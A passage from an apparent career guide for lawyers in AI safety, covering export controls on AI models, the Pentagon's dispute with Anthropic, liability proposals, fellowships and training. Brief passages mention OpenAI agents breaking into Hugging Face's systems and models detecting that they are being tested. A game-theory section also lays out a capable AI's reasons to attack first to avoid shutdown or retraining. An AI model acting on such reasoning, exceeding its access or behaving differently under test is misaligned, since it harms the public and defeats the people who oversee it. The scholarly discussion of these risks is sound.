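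No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. Commerce could therefore send the same kind of letter to another developer, whose lawyers would have no ruling to cite.

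### Does the United States now license AI models?

Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an order that seemed to rule this out, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

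The administration finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework limits employees' access to a model during the review and requires detailed logs of who uses it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Fortune, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether developers may share those models with foreign governments (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

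Conner argues that this is licensing in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. No statute required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the government act against a competitor. Conner's think tank opposes the administration on most issues, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes an involuntary approval system.

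Sacks argued the opposite when the president signed the order. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, he said the order should apply only to models with a big jump in hacking ability, and that cutting the review from 90 days to 30 lets companies take part without delaying a release. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* also judged the order timid. Both judgments came before the action against Anthropic.

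Section 3(c) is narrower than it sounds because it limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have and says that nobody can enforce the order in court. Commerce could therefore use export law without breaching the order, and Anthropic couldn't have sued over the disclaimer. So the disclaimer is a poor answer to Conner, who is concerned with what companies expect to happen if they refuse.

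I think "licensing" is literally accurate for two models over 18 days in June. Other developers face an informal system backed by a threat. That may be worse than a formal system, because an ordinary licensing law would give them published standards, a deadline and an appeal.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Government contracts lawyers also had a dispute to handle, between Anthropic and the Defense Department. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", without Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic explained in its Washington brief that it had to challenge the designations in two courts, in California and Washington (Anthropic, 2026).

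Anthropic won its case in California, where Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March and set it aside on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair process before acting. Officials had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security and kept negotiating a contract with it after the designation, which Lin found inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

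The Washington court, however, refused in April to pause the second designation, which stops defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk. The judges gave more weight to the military's control over its suppliers during a conflict than to one company's financial loss. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess the defence secretary at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The case was still pending in late August, so the California victory had removed only one of the two designations.

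*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the military's problem, which is that commanders can't plan around a system if its maker may object to a lawful use. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker one for stopping contractors from using the product. Lawyers who negotiate these contracts should settle the permitted uses, and who decides doubtful cases, before the military depends on the model.

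### Investment reviews and smuggling cases

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, can review a foreign investor's stake in an American AI company and recommend that the president block it. Some investors must notify the committee in advance if exporting the company's technology to them would require a licence, so deal lawyers need the same classification memo as exporters. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have also banned some American investments in Chinese AI companies and required notice of others.

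Prosecutors and defence lawyers work on chip smuggling cases. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced a case in Texas over a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, some under false labels. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendants knew they were breaking the law, so they look for messages about fake buyers and altered paperwork. Chip companies also hire people to check resellers to prevent shipments from being diverted.

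For a lawyer worried about catastrophic risk, chip enforcement has a clearer purpose than much of this work, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips. But it mainly affects who can build those models and does little to make an American developer more careful.

### Who hires these lawyers?

| Employer | Typical work | Common way in |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Drafts rules; advises on licences and penalties | Trade practice at a law firm |
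| Justice Department | Prosecutes smuggling; defends agencies in court | Clerkship, then the department's entry programme or a prosecutor's office |
| Defense Department | Reviews licence applications; negotiates AI contracts | Military legal service or government contracts practice |
| Law firms | Classify products, apply for licences, run investigations | Associate in a trade group, often in Washington |
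| Chip and cloud companies | Screen customers, train sales staff, audit resellers | Law firm, agency or compliance analyst post |

The June order created new work for private lawyers almost at once. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider checking AI users' nationality. Many compliance jobs don't require a law degree, and a year spent classifying products is good preparation for practising trade law later.

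Many government posts need a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. Candidates can't apply for one independently; an agency or contractor first offers them a job, and investigators then examine their finances, foreign contacts, travel and drug use. The investigation often takes months, so applicants are better off keeping their current job until it is finished. Cannabis use can cause problems even where state law allows it, and lying about it is usually worse. A lawyer without a clearance can still advise on most chip exports, but can't see the National Security Agency's tests of frontier models.

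Clearances normally require US citizenship, as do most federal jobs. Foreign lawyers have more options at firms and companies, though some matters involve files they can't open without a licence. Employers sometimes reject all non-citizens for this reason, which can be illegal. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay a $365,000 penalty after the Justice Department found that its export compliance checks discriminated against non-citizens with permission to work.

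## Is legal scholarship on catastrophic AI risk a workable career?

Scholars who write about catastrophic AI risk have no client, so they can propose rules that no company or agency has asked for. They write long articles for law journals, shorter essays for a wider audience, and comments on bills. A few people make a career of this. The safest route is to be someone a law school would also hire to teach an ordinary subject, such as torts (the law of civil wrongs like negligence).

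### Charging developers for near misses

Gabriel Weil, who teaches torts at Touro University, starts from the problem that the threat of lawsuits gives AI developers too little financial reason to avoid the worst outcomes. If an AI system killed a million people, the compensation would bankrupt its developer and exceed any insurance policy, and after human extinction nobody could sue.

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to "pull forward" the missing liability. When a system does a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have gone far worse, the court would add punitive damages, which come on top of compensation, for the catastrophe the developer risked. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

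S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- **N** is the expected harm too large to compensate, meaning its chance multiplied by its size. The jury uses the estimate a reasonable developer would have made when it trained or released the system.
- **CP** is the plaintiff's own compensation, and **CT** is the total compensable harm to be expected from the system.
- **EP** measures how much the precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. **EA** is the average for all the system's compensable harms.

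If only one kind of accident is possible, EP equals EA, and CT is the chance of the accident multiplied by CP. The formula then reduces to N divided by the chance of the accident. Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 10 million chance of a $100 trillion loss, an expected loss of $10 million. If the compensable accident has a 1% chance of happening, punitive damages are $1 billion. Before release, the developer faces a 1% chance of paying $1 billion, so it expects to pay $10 million, which equals the expected loss it imposes on everyone else.

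| Chance of the compensable accident | Accidents for every catastrophe | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | $100 million |
| 1% | 100,000 | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | $10 billion |
| 0.001% | 100 | $1 trillion |

In the hypothetical in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024), punitive damages are not divided by the chance of the accident that triggers them. An AI system deceives 100 people into joining a risky drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or $2 billion in expected harm, so each plaintiff gets $20 million in punitive damages. But if the trial had only a one in ten chance of going wrong, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Full deterrence would take a total award of $20 billion. A legislature that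 adopted punitive damages of this kind would have to tell juries which calculation to use.

### Objections to Weil's proposal

Experts disagree enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a tenfold difference in that estimate changes the damages award tenfold. Weil answers that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he adds that juries' estimates can be imprecise as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low. This is the weak point in his answer, because jurors who find extinction far-fetched would all lean toward low estimates.

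Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, so a developer might be unable to pay the award in the last row of the table. The scheme also works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes, and Weil accepts in *Your AI Breaks It?* that ten per catastrophe would probably be too few. He would also require developers to buy more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase, so that a cautious insurer has to approve each release. But a developer might learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The EP term is meant to deal with this by reducing the award where the two risks have little in common.

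**Judges.** Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and Weil's drug-trial award is 200 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, which is a problem for an award based on a danger to everyone. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) gives Weil some support, because the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm.

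Weil doesn't expect judges to make the change on their own. He thinks a statute is more likely and would also give companies the fair warning the Constitution requires. But he told AXRP that legislatures "almost never" make it easier to sue. A statute would also have to change how damages for deaths are calculated. In almost every state, they leave out the value of a life to the person who lost it, so under a literal reading of the law, damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero.

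Cristian Trout, who writes on AI insurance, argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that Weil's awards would send developers a "very oblique and noisy signal" about which precautions to take. He wants the government instead to insure the uninsurable risks and charge each developer according to its risk. His *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) adds strict but limited liability with compulsory private insurance, as in the nuclear industry. Weil replies that engineers know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, and that capping liability leaves the public to bear the worst losses.

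Trout's premiums have the advantage that developers would pay them even if no near miss ever happened. But an official would have to set them using the same uncertain estimates that Weil would give to a jury.

### AI systems that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI and three co-authors worry about "AI henchmen", agents that will commit crimes for whoever controls them. A human employee may refuse an illegal order, partly out of fear of prison, but an agent has no such fear. *Law-Following AI* therefore argues that developers should design agents that refuse to break the law, especially agents that do the government's work. It also argues that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights or treating them as persons.

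OpenAI's agents are a good test case because breaking into Hugging Face's computers would probably be a crime if a person did it. A law-following agent would have had to recognise this and stop, even if the break-in helped with its task. Lawyers can specify how an agent should behave in such a case, but they need engineers to make it behave that way.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey a wider field. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to act as people intend, and the 17 authors, who include lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, see three uses for law in it:

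- **Content.** Developers train systems to comply with legal rules, as O'Keefe proposes.
- **Interpretation.** Judges have methods for applying vague rules to new facts, such as comparing a case with earlier ones. An AI system could use similar methods to apply its developer's written principles.
- **Structure.** Legal concepts for relationships of trust become models for the relationship between a system and its user.

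The argument for using law is that it is more legitimate than leaving the decision to companies. Each company currently decides how its own models should behave, whereas legislators in a democracy answer to voters for the rules they make.

It is much less clear which law an agent should follow. If a user in Texas asks an agent running on a server in Ireland to send a message to someone in Singapore, at least three legal systems could apply. Some laws are unjust, and many crimes depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to software. A catastrophic act may also be legal because no legislature foresaw it. Kolt and colleagues accept that obeying the law is only a "lower bound" for good behaviour.

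A developer could adopt this idea by changing how it trains its models, without waiting for a court or legislature. Scholars in this field therefore have an audience among engineers, and need to write proposals that engineers can test.

### Rights for AI systems

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, wrote *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They suggest giving sufficiently capable AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs done to them, mainly as a way to protect people.

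Their argument uses game theory. Suppose a capable system has goals that people dislike. People have a reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the system has a reason to strike first. To use invented numbers, say that peace is worth 3 to each side, a successful surprise attack 5, mutual conflict 1, and being attacked while staying peaceful 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

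Trade can change this if an AI system can keep what it earns and enforce its contracts, because both sides then gain from each further deal. If those gains raise the value of peace to 7, an attack worth 5 no longer makes sense against a peaceful opponent. Attacking still makes sense for a side that expects to be attacked, so the two sides have to build trust through many small deals. Salib and Goldstein think rights protecting an AI system's welfare would do less for human safety than these property and contract rights, because people gain little from respecting them.

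The argument depends on people having something the system wants and can't easily take. A system far stronger than humanity might prefer to take it. Even a peaceful one could use its property rights to accumulate wealth and influence until people had little say over their own future. The system must also trust that its rights will last, which it may not if the next legislature can repeal them.

### From articles to a teaching post

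Most American law professors first publish articles, then complete a fellowship, then enter a national hiring season. Candidates apply in late summer for jobs that begin a year later. Law schools expect excellent grades, often a clerkship, some publications and a polished new paper to present at interviews.

Two fellowships now prepare people who work on AI risk to enter this market. The Institute for Law & AI's fellowship pays $130,000 a year for two years, with a possible third. Fellows get a mentor and mock interviews, and don't have to teach. The first round of applications closed in July 2026. The University of Alabama School of Law's advertisement, *AI Risk Governance Fellow*, is for a one-year post, renewable once, in a programme led by the law professor Yonathan Arbel. The advertisement describes the pay as "nationally competitive" but gives no figure.

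Someone who starts a two-year fellowship in September 2027 and needs a job by the summer of 2029 must apply in August 2028, after only 11 months of writing. A one-year fellow whose contract isn't renewed has to apply almost immediately. Fellows therefore need at least one paper well under way before the fellowship starts.

Hiring committees care about independence and may suspect that a donor-funded institute wants particular conclusions. The Institute for Law & AI promises not to let outside funders choose fellows or direct their research, and it doesn't review articles before publication. But it selects fellows partly for their research interests, so it still influences which questions people study.

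Few permanent posts are available. According to the law professor Sarah Lawsky's annual counts, American law schools have reported about 60 to 130 new tenure-track hires across all subjects in most years since the mid-2010s, which is less than one per school. Even if one in 20 of those hires were a scholar of AI, that would be three to six people a year nationwide, and most of them would probably work on privacy, copyright or discrimination.

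Candidates improve their chances if they can teach a required course. A scholar of torts or administrative law who writes about AI can keep teaching if interest in AI risk fades. Weil was already a professor with a background in environmental law when he spent the summer of 2023 on a research fellowship with people from other fields. By February 2026 he was an associate professor and a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, according to Harvard College (2026).

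Europe has no common hiring season. British law schools usually expect a PhD. In Germany, a future professor normally writes a doctorate and then a second major thesis, the *Habilitation*, and often gets a first permanent chair at around 40. But many doctoral researchers in Germany and the Netherlands are salaried employees, so it can be easier to start a research career there than to get a permanent post. Knowledge of the EU AI Act helps in Europe but is much less useful to an American hiring committee.

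People who don't get teaching jobs can still use their research in other jobs. Former summer fellows of the Institute for Law & AI have gone on to work at the US Commerce Department, the EU's AI Office, AI companies and think tanks. But an associate who leaves a large firm for a fellowship takes a big pay cut and may find it harder to return after several years away from clients.

### Have the articles changed any laws?

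Weil's liability work offers the clearest link between an article and a bill. In February 2025 he testified for a Rhode Island bill that would make developers liable when their systems injure people who weren't using them. *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (Weil, 2025) describes the bill's principle as giving victims a remedy whenever a human who did the same thing would be liable. The Rhode Island General Assembly quoted him in its announcement. Neither the testimony nor the announcement says that he wrote the bill or mentions damages for near misses.

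The bill stalled in the state senate that March, when a committee held it for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). House members tried again in February 2026 with the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). Gilrein (2026), who represents the technology trade group TechNet, objected that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety. That argument is weak because a developer that pays for every accident saves money by preventing accidents. His warning that the state would become a "national outlier" probably worries legislators more.

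In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Weil is also concerned about these third parties, who never chose to use the system, but the overlap doesn't prove that Trahan's staff took the idea from his work.

California did not adopt one of Weil's main recommendations. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned that insurance probably wouldn't make developers careful unless they were also liable for harm. The group's experts drew up principles for regulating frontier AI, and SB 53 contains versions of their proposals on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers, but it creates neither a new liability rule nor an insurance requirement. The scholars the governor invited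 to advise therefore had much more influence than those who sent in comments.

The evidence for the other two ideas, law-following AI and rights for AI systems, is weaker still. Kolt and colleagues note that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both refer to AI conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it. This fits the idea of law-following AI, but the drafters may have reached that wording independently. Some states have moved away from rights for AI systems, with Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passing laws against treating AI as a legal person.

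Antitrust is the area where scholars have come closest to supplying the content of a bill. Contributors to Just Security developed a proposal on sharing safety information, then advised the senators who introduced a bill. Their proposal offered legislators a specific solution to a narrow problem, whereas Weil's proposal on punitive damages would change a doctrine that applies to every industry.

Courts can take even longer. Justice Roger Traynor of California proposed strict liability for defective products in 1944. The scholar William Prosser argued for it in a famous 1960 article, and Traynor's court adopted it in 1963. Prosser then helped write it into the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of tort law, which many other states followed. The institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, so today's scholars have a similar way to reach judges.

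Slow journals are a smaller obstacle than slow courts. Weil spent about six months on his 80-page article, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and put the draft online without waiting for a journal. He told AXRP that he wants the proposal "fleshed out and ready to go" for when politicians are willing to act. A scholar who expects dangerous systems within a few years should probably draft the statute along with the article.

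## What must a lawyer learn, and how do lawyers move into AI safety work?

A lawyer entering this field needs enough technical knowledge to ask engineers good questions and recognize bad answers, but seldom needs to program. The most common topics are how developers train and test models, how they measure computing power, and what their systems record.

### Technical knowledge for particular tasks

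A lawyer needs to know who shaped an AI model and how, because a complaint that alleges only bad "training" could name the wrong company and ask for the wrong documents. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer to double a dose, and a lawyer has to read or write the complaint. The developer trained the model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tuned it, which means adjusting its behaviour with smaller sets of examples. A vendor may have fine-tuned it again for pharmacies, and the pharmacy probably wrote standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation. If the error comes from those instructions, the pharmacy is the obvious defendant and the main exhibit may be one page of text. If it comes from the vendor's fine-tuning, the lawyer needs the vendor's training examples.

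To judge a safety claim, a lawyer needs some knowledge of evaluations, the tests that developers run on their models. A developer might report that its model failed at a dangerous task in all 50 attempts, but a model that succeeds on average once in 20 tries would still fail 50 times in a row about 8% of the time. The lawyer should also ask which version the developer tested, whether the safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed, and whether the model could detect that it was being tested.

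Statutory thresholds need a little arithmetic. To check a model against SB 53's line of 10²⁶ computing operations, engineers often estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁵, just below the line. But SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and similar changes. If these add 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. A lawyer who asked only about the original training run would get this wrong. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should then include only those. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, so this one would have crossed the European line long before.

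Lawyers need to understand logs because companies delete them on a schedule. A party that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant evidence. For an AI agent, that evidence includes the conversation, the model version, the standing instructions, the tools and files the agent used, and any warnings from safety filters. Nobody can reliably recreate these later, since a model may answer the same question differently and the developer may have retired that version. In May 2025 a judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the duty to keep new ones lasted until September.

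### Is it enough to prepare as for an expert witness?

Sean Perryman, a former congressional counsel now at Uber, told the panel at Vanderbilt Law School that a young lawyer should approach AI like the subject of an expert witness's testimony, by doing the research and learning which questions to ask, without expecting to become "the guru on this topic". The other panellists mostly agreed, and thought a lawyer should know the stages of software development. Asad Ramzanali, who worked on technology policy in the White House, added that even small experiments with AI tools show what the tools can't do.

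*What lawyers can do for AI safety*, by a barrister with more than ten years in litigation and human rights, argues that AI safety is short of political will rather than research, and that lawyers can help because they have access to legislators, judges and the media. If that is right, a lawyer who spends a year studying machine learning is neglecting the more useful skill of advocacy.

Some people in AI safety want lawyers to study the problem in more depth, because they have seen experienced professionals arrive, apply their usual methods at once and misunderstand it. They also want people who can read the research itself, because anyone relying on summaries won't see where a company could satisfy a rule without reducing the risk. *AI Safety Law-a-thon* makes a similar point about commercial lawyers. Its organiser suspects that contracts for frontier AI would face far more scrutiny if senior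 counsel understood how models can come to pursue unintended goals.

Perryman's standard suits litigation, where the question is narrow, the lawyer has months to prepare and can hire an expert, and the other side will point out mistakes. It is also adequate for most compliance work. But it is too low for a regulatory counsel who has 72 hours to decide whether an incident is reportable, or for a committee lawyer who must choose a threshold that will bind an industry. Either may have nobody to ask. A lawyer aiming for one of those jobs could take a developer's published safety report, write down which of its claims the evidence supports, and have a researcher check the result.

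### Courses and degrees

Law schools teach both the law of AI and the use of AI in legal work, sometimes under very similar names. UC Law San Francisco has a programme on AI policy with instructors from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, according to the school's *LexLab Program Prepares Lawyers for the Frontlines of AI Policy and Practice* (2026). It is also launching a three-day "Law & AI Certificate Lab", which teaches people to build legal tools, according to Hill's *University of California law school offers intensive course on AI legal tool* (2026). National Jurist's *How 20 innovative law schools are preparing students for the future* (2026) begins with Suffolk University students who help to build technology.

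Law360's *Berkeley Plans AI Certificate Program For Law Students* reports that Berkeley's law school will probably offer a certificate in the legal issues around AI. The school's dean thinks AI touches too many areas of law to be taught in isolated classes. A clinic may be better than a certificate or classes for a student who wants evidence to show an employer. Students in Berkeley's Samuelson Clinic and Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic do technology law work for real clients, and their supervisors can later describe that work to employers.

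Catastrophic risk gets much less teaching time. Harvard Law School's *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* (2025) was a one-hour lunch talk by Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib, with time for questions about careers.

Europe has several options for practitioners:

- **Oxford** will run a three-day course for about 40 lawyers in April 2027. It costs £3,600 plus £350 for accommodation, and Oxford Faculty of Law's *Advanced Programme AI Law and Policy* is openly for lawyers who want to lead AI work for clients or advise their own organisations.
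- **The British Institute of International and Comparative Law** taught eight two-hour sessions online this autumn. BIICL's *Short Course AI Regulation* included an introduction to how AI systems work, then compared the EU AI Act with rules elsewhere.
- **ENLIGHT**, a network of European universities, puts law and AI students together so that each group learns the other's basic ideas. ENLIGHT's *AI and Law* carries six credits, which normally means at least 150 hours of work.

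Specialist master's degrees are also appearing. The European Law and Governance School launched one in June 2026 with a webinar, EPLO's *Regulating AI in the EU* (2026), on subjects such as enforcement of the AI Act and the environmental impact of AI. Tuition at a leading American school can exceed $70,000, and the statutes taught may change within a year, so a master's makes most sense for someone who also needs it to qualify in another country.

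### The IAPP certificate

The best-known qualification in AI governance is IAPP's Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate, or AIGP. It covers the basics of AI governance, the relevant laws and standards, and how to govern AI during development and use. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study. The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, 85 of which are scored, according to IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*. In February 2026, IAPP expanded the section on AI statutes beyond the EU AI Act.

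The AIGP exam costs $799, or $649 for IAPP members, and the official online course costs about $995, according to Training Camp's *AIGP Certification*. Training Camp, which sells courses, advises people who plan to stay in the field to join IAPP first. Membership costs $295 a year and replaces a $250 maintenance fee that covers two years. Over two years, the exam and fees cost a member $1,239 and a non-member $1,049, so it isn't worth joining only to save money on the certificate.

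Thirty hours of study is enough to learn the vocabulary of a corporate AI governance team, but not to judge whether a developer's test for biological weapons risk was sound. The syllabus has no separate heading for catastrophic risk.

### AI safety courses for practising lawyers

The European Seminar on Frontier AI and Law is meant to fill that gap. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, is organising it with help from the head of legal at EquiStamp, an AI evaluations company. The seminar teaches practising lawyers, data protection officers and compliance staff the basics of AI safety through concepts they already use. It is too new for there to be a record of what participants do afterwards.

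The AI Safety Law-a-thon requires a much smaller commitment. Each team pairs a lawyer with a technical safety researcher to work on a problem drawn from legal practice. Experts, including Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, then comment on the result (*AI Safety Law-a-thon*). The lawyer gets a piece of written work and a researcher to call with later questions.

### Does any of this training help people get hired?

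None of these courses has published evidence that it does. The AIGP may not be the cause of the 26% pay gap that IAPP found. Heather Domin, who leads responsible AI at the technology company HCLTech, says the certificate stands out in recruiting, but she holds it herself, and the quotation appears in IAPP's own *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025* (2025).

Revelio Labs' *Are AI Certifications Worth It?* (2026) has better data on a different kind of certificate. It matched workers who earned an AI certificate with similar workers who didn't, and compared the next job each group moved to:

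| Next job | With certificate | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Changed role | 72.5% | 68.6% |
| Moved to a more senior role | 38.9% | 33.9% |
| Average rise in salary | 23.4% | 18.2% |

These differences are modest, and ambition may explain part of them, as Revelio Labs concedes. Certificate holders already earned about $8,000 more than others in the same occupation and at the same level. The comparison also includes only people who changed jobs, so it can't show whether a certificate helps someone find a job. More than 45% of the certificates came from LinkedIn Learning, whose short courses have little in common with the AIGP.

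Job advertisements don't answer the question either. *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues, 2025) searched more than four million postings for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023 for governance skills. Postings show what employers ask for, not whom they hire, and these predate nearly all the laws that now create the work.

The AIGP is still a reasonable choice for a privacy or compliance lawyer whose employer will pay for it. Someone who wants to work on catastrophic risk would do better to spend the 30 hours writing something a potential employer can read.

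### Fellowships and one-year posts

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) runs the main entry programmes for lawyers. Its American summer fellowship is open to students, including those about to start law school, as well as practising lawyers and academics, and doesn't require earlier work on AI. Each fellow works with a mentor on a project such as an article, a policy brief or advice to policymakers. The next fellowship runs from 14 June to 20 August 2027, and applications close on 29 January, according to LawAI. The application form takes about 20 minutes and is followed by two short interviews, one of which is recorded without an interviewer. Candidates should hear by mid-March.

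LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships* describes two more summer tracks, one on EU law and one called Legal Frontiers, which accepts people from other disciplines. GovAI, a research organisation with offices in London and Washington, has a winter fellowship that is not specifically for lawyers (GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*).

| Programme | Place | Pay | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawAI summer, US law | Washington | $2,000 a week, plus $10,000 for moving | Study or practice of US law |
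| LawAI summer, EU law | Cambridge, UK | £1,000 a week, plus £7,000 for moving | Study or practice of EU law |
| LawAI summer, Legal Frontiers | Mostly remote | $1,800 a week in the US; £1,000 in the UK and EU | Usually knowledge of US, EU or UK law and policy |
| LawAI research scholar, one year | Cambridge or remote | $100,000–$140,000; senior scholars $125,000–$175,000 | Legal background, strong writing |
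| GovAI winter, three months | Washington | $21,000 | Right to work in the US |

Fellowship pay has improved since 2023, when the *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023* (2023) offered $10,000 for eight to 12 weeks, or at most $1,250 a week. The Legal Priorities Project, which offered the fellowship, later became LawAI.

LawAI doesn't publish an acceptance rate, but it says it gets too many applications to give individual feedback. A sensible applicant therefore assumes that most people are rejected and applies elsewhere too. Former fellows have joined the UK AI Security Institute, as well as the same agencies, companies and think tanks as other LawAI alumni (LawAI). But a list of destinations doesn't show how many fellows found such jobs, or whether they would have found them without the fellowship.

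The research scholar post is closer to an ordinary job. Scholars do their own research, comment on bills and sometimes advise governments. The last round closed in April 2026 and included a two-hour work test (LawAI). The contract lasts only a year, so a scholar has to start looking for the next job after a few months. LawAI's academic fellowship, for people who want to become professors, lasts longer.

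### Moves from five starting points

| Starting point | Skill that transfers | Gap | First project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law student | Research and long writing | No practical experience | Ten pages applying SB 53's definition of a safety incident to one real event |
| Junior associate | Careful drafting against deadlines | No public work on AI safety | An article comparing incident reports in California, New York and the EU |
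| Privacy lawyer | Turning a statute into procedures | How AI agents fail | New questions about agents for the employer's assessment form, tried out on one agent |
| Senior litigator | Testing evidence and witnesses | How to read an evaluation | A model letter demanding that a developer preserve its logs |
| Government attorney | Investigative powers and rulemaking | Often no engineer to consult | A standard document request for AI incidents |

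A law student can start with a summer fellowship and still take a clerkship or a law firm job afterwards. An associate has less free time and would usually need unpaid leave or a gap between jobs to do a ten-week fellowship. Perryman advises lawyers to write articles, give talks and join bar associations while still in an unrelated job. An associate should get the firm's permission before publishing, particularly if the firm has AI developers as clients.

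Privacy lawyers have the best-documented route into companies. Jessica Lee spent almost ten years at Google, where she managed a team of privacy lawyers, and now leads OpenAI's global privacy legal team, according to IAPP. That is a senior job at a frontier developer, though it is still about privacy. Dawn Maruna took a less direct path to AI governance at Palo Alto Networks, working in IT management and software training before law school, then in insurance law, and then drafting technology contracts for companies. IAPP's case studies suggest that companies starting an AI governance programme often choose a manager from privacy or data management.

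For a senior litigator, the barrister's current projects are a useful model. They include tracking what judges say about AI in their decisions and working out whether AI evaluations should have standards of proof, as trials do. The barrister also suggests a database of experts who could testify about AI safety. All of this work uses courtroom experience, and a litigator can start it without changing employers. The barrister's plan is still at an early stage, however, so it isn't yet clear whether such projects lead to a job.

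A government attorney with long experience may especially appeal to LawAI, which offers to pay above its normal salary range for people with more than a decade in federal agencies. The attorney should talk to an ethics officer before applying anywhere, because federal law permanently bars former employees from representing someone else before the government on a specific case in which they took a substantial part while in government.

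Safety organisations also need lawyers for their own affairs. GovAI's *General Counsel* post, now closed, involved dozens of visas a year, charity law, and lobbying rules in the US, the UK and the EU. It paid $150,000 to $210,000 and required no background in AI. An immigration or nonprofit lawyer could have been a better candidate than someone who had published articles on catastrophic risk.

### Lawyers outside the US and the EU

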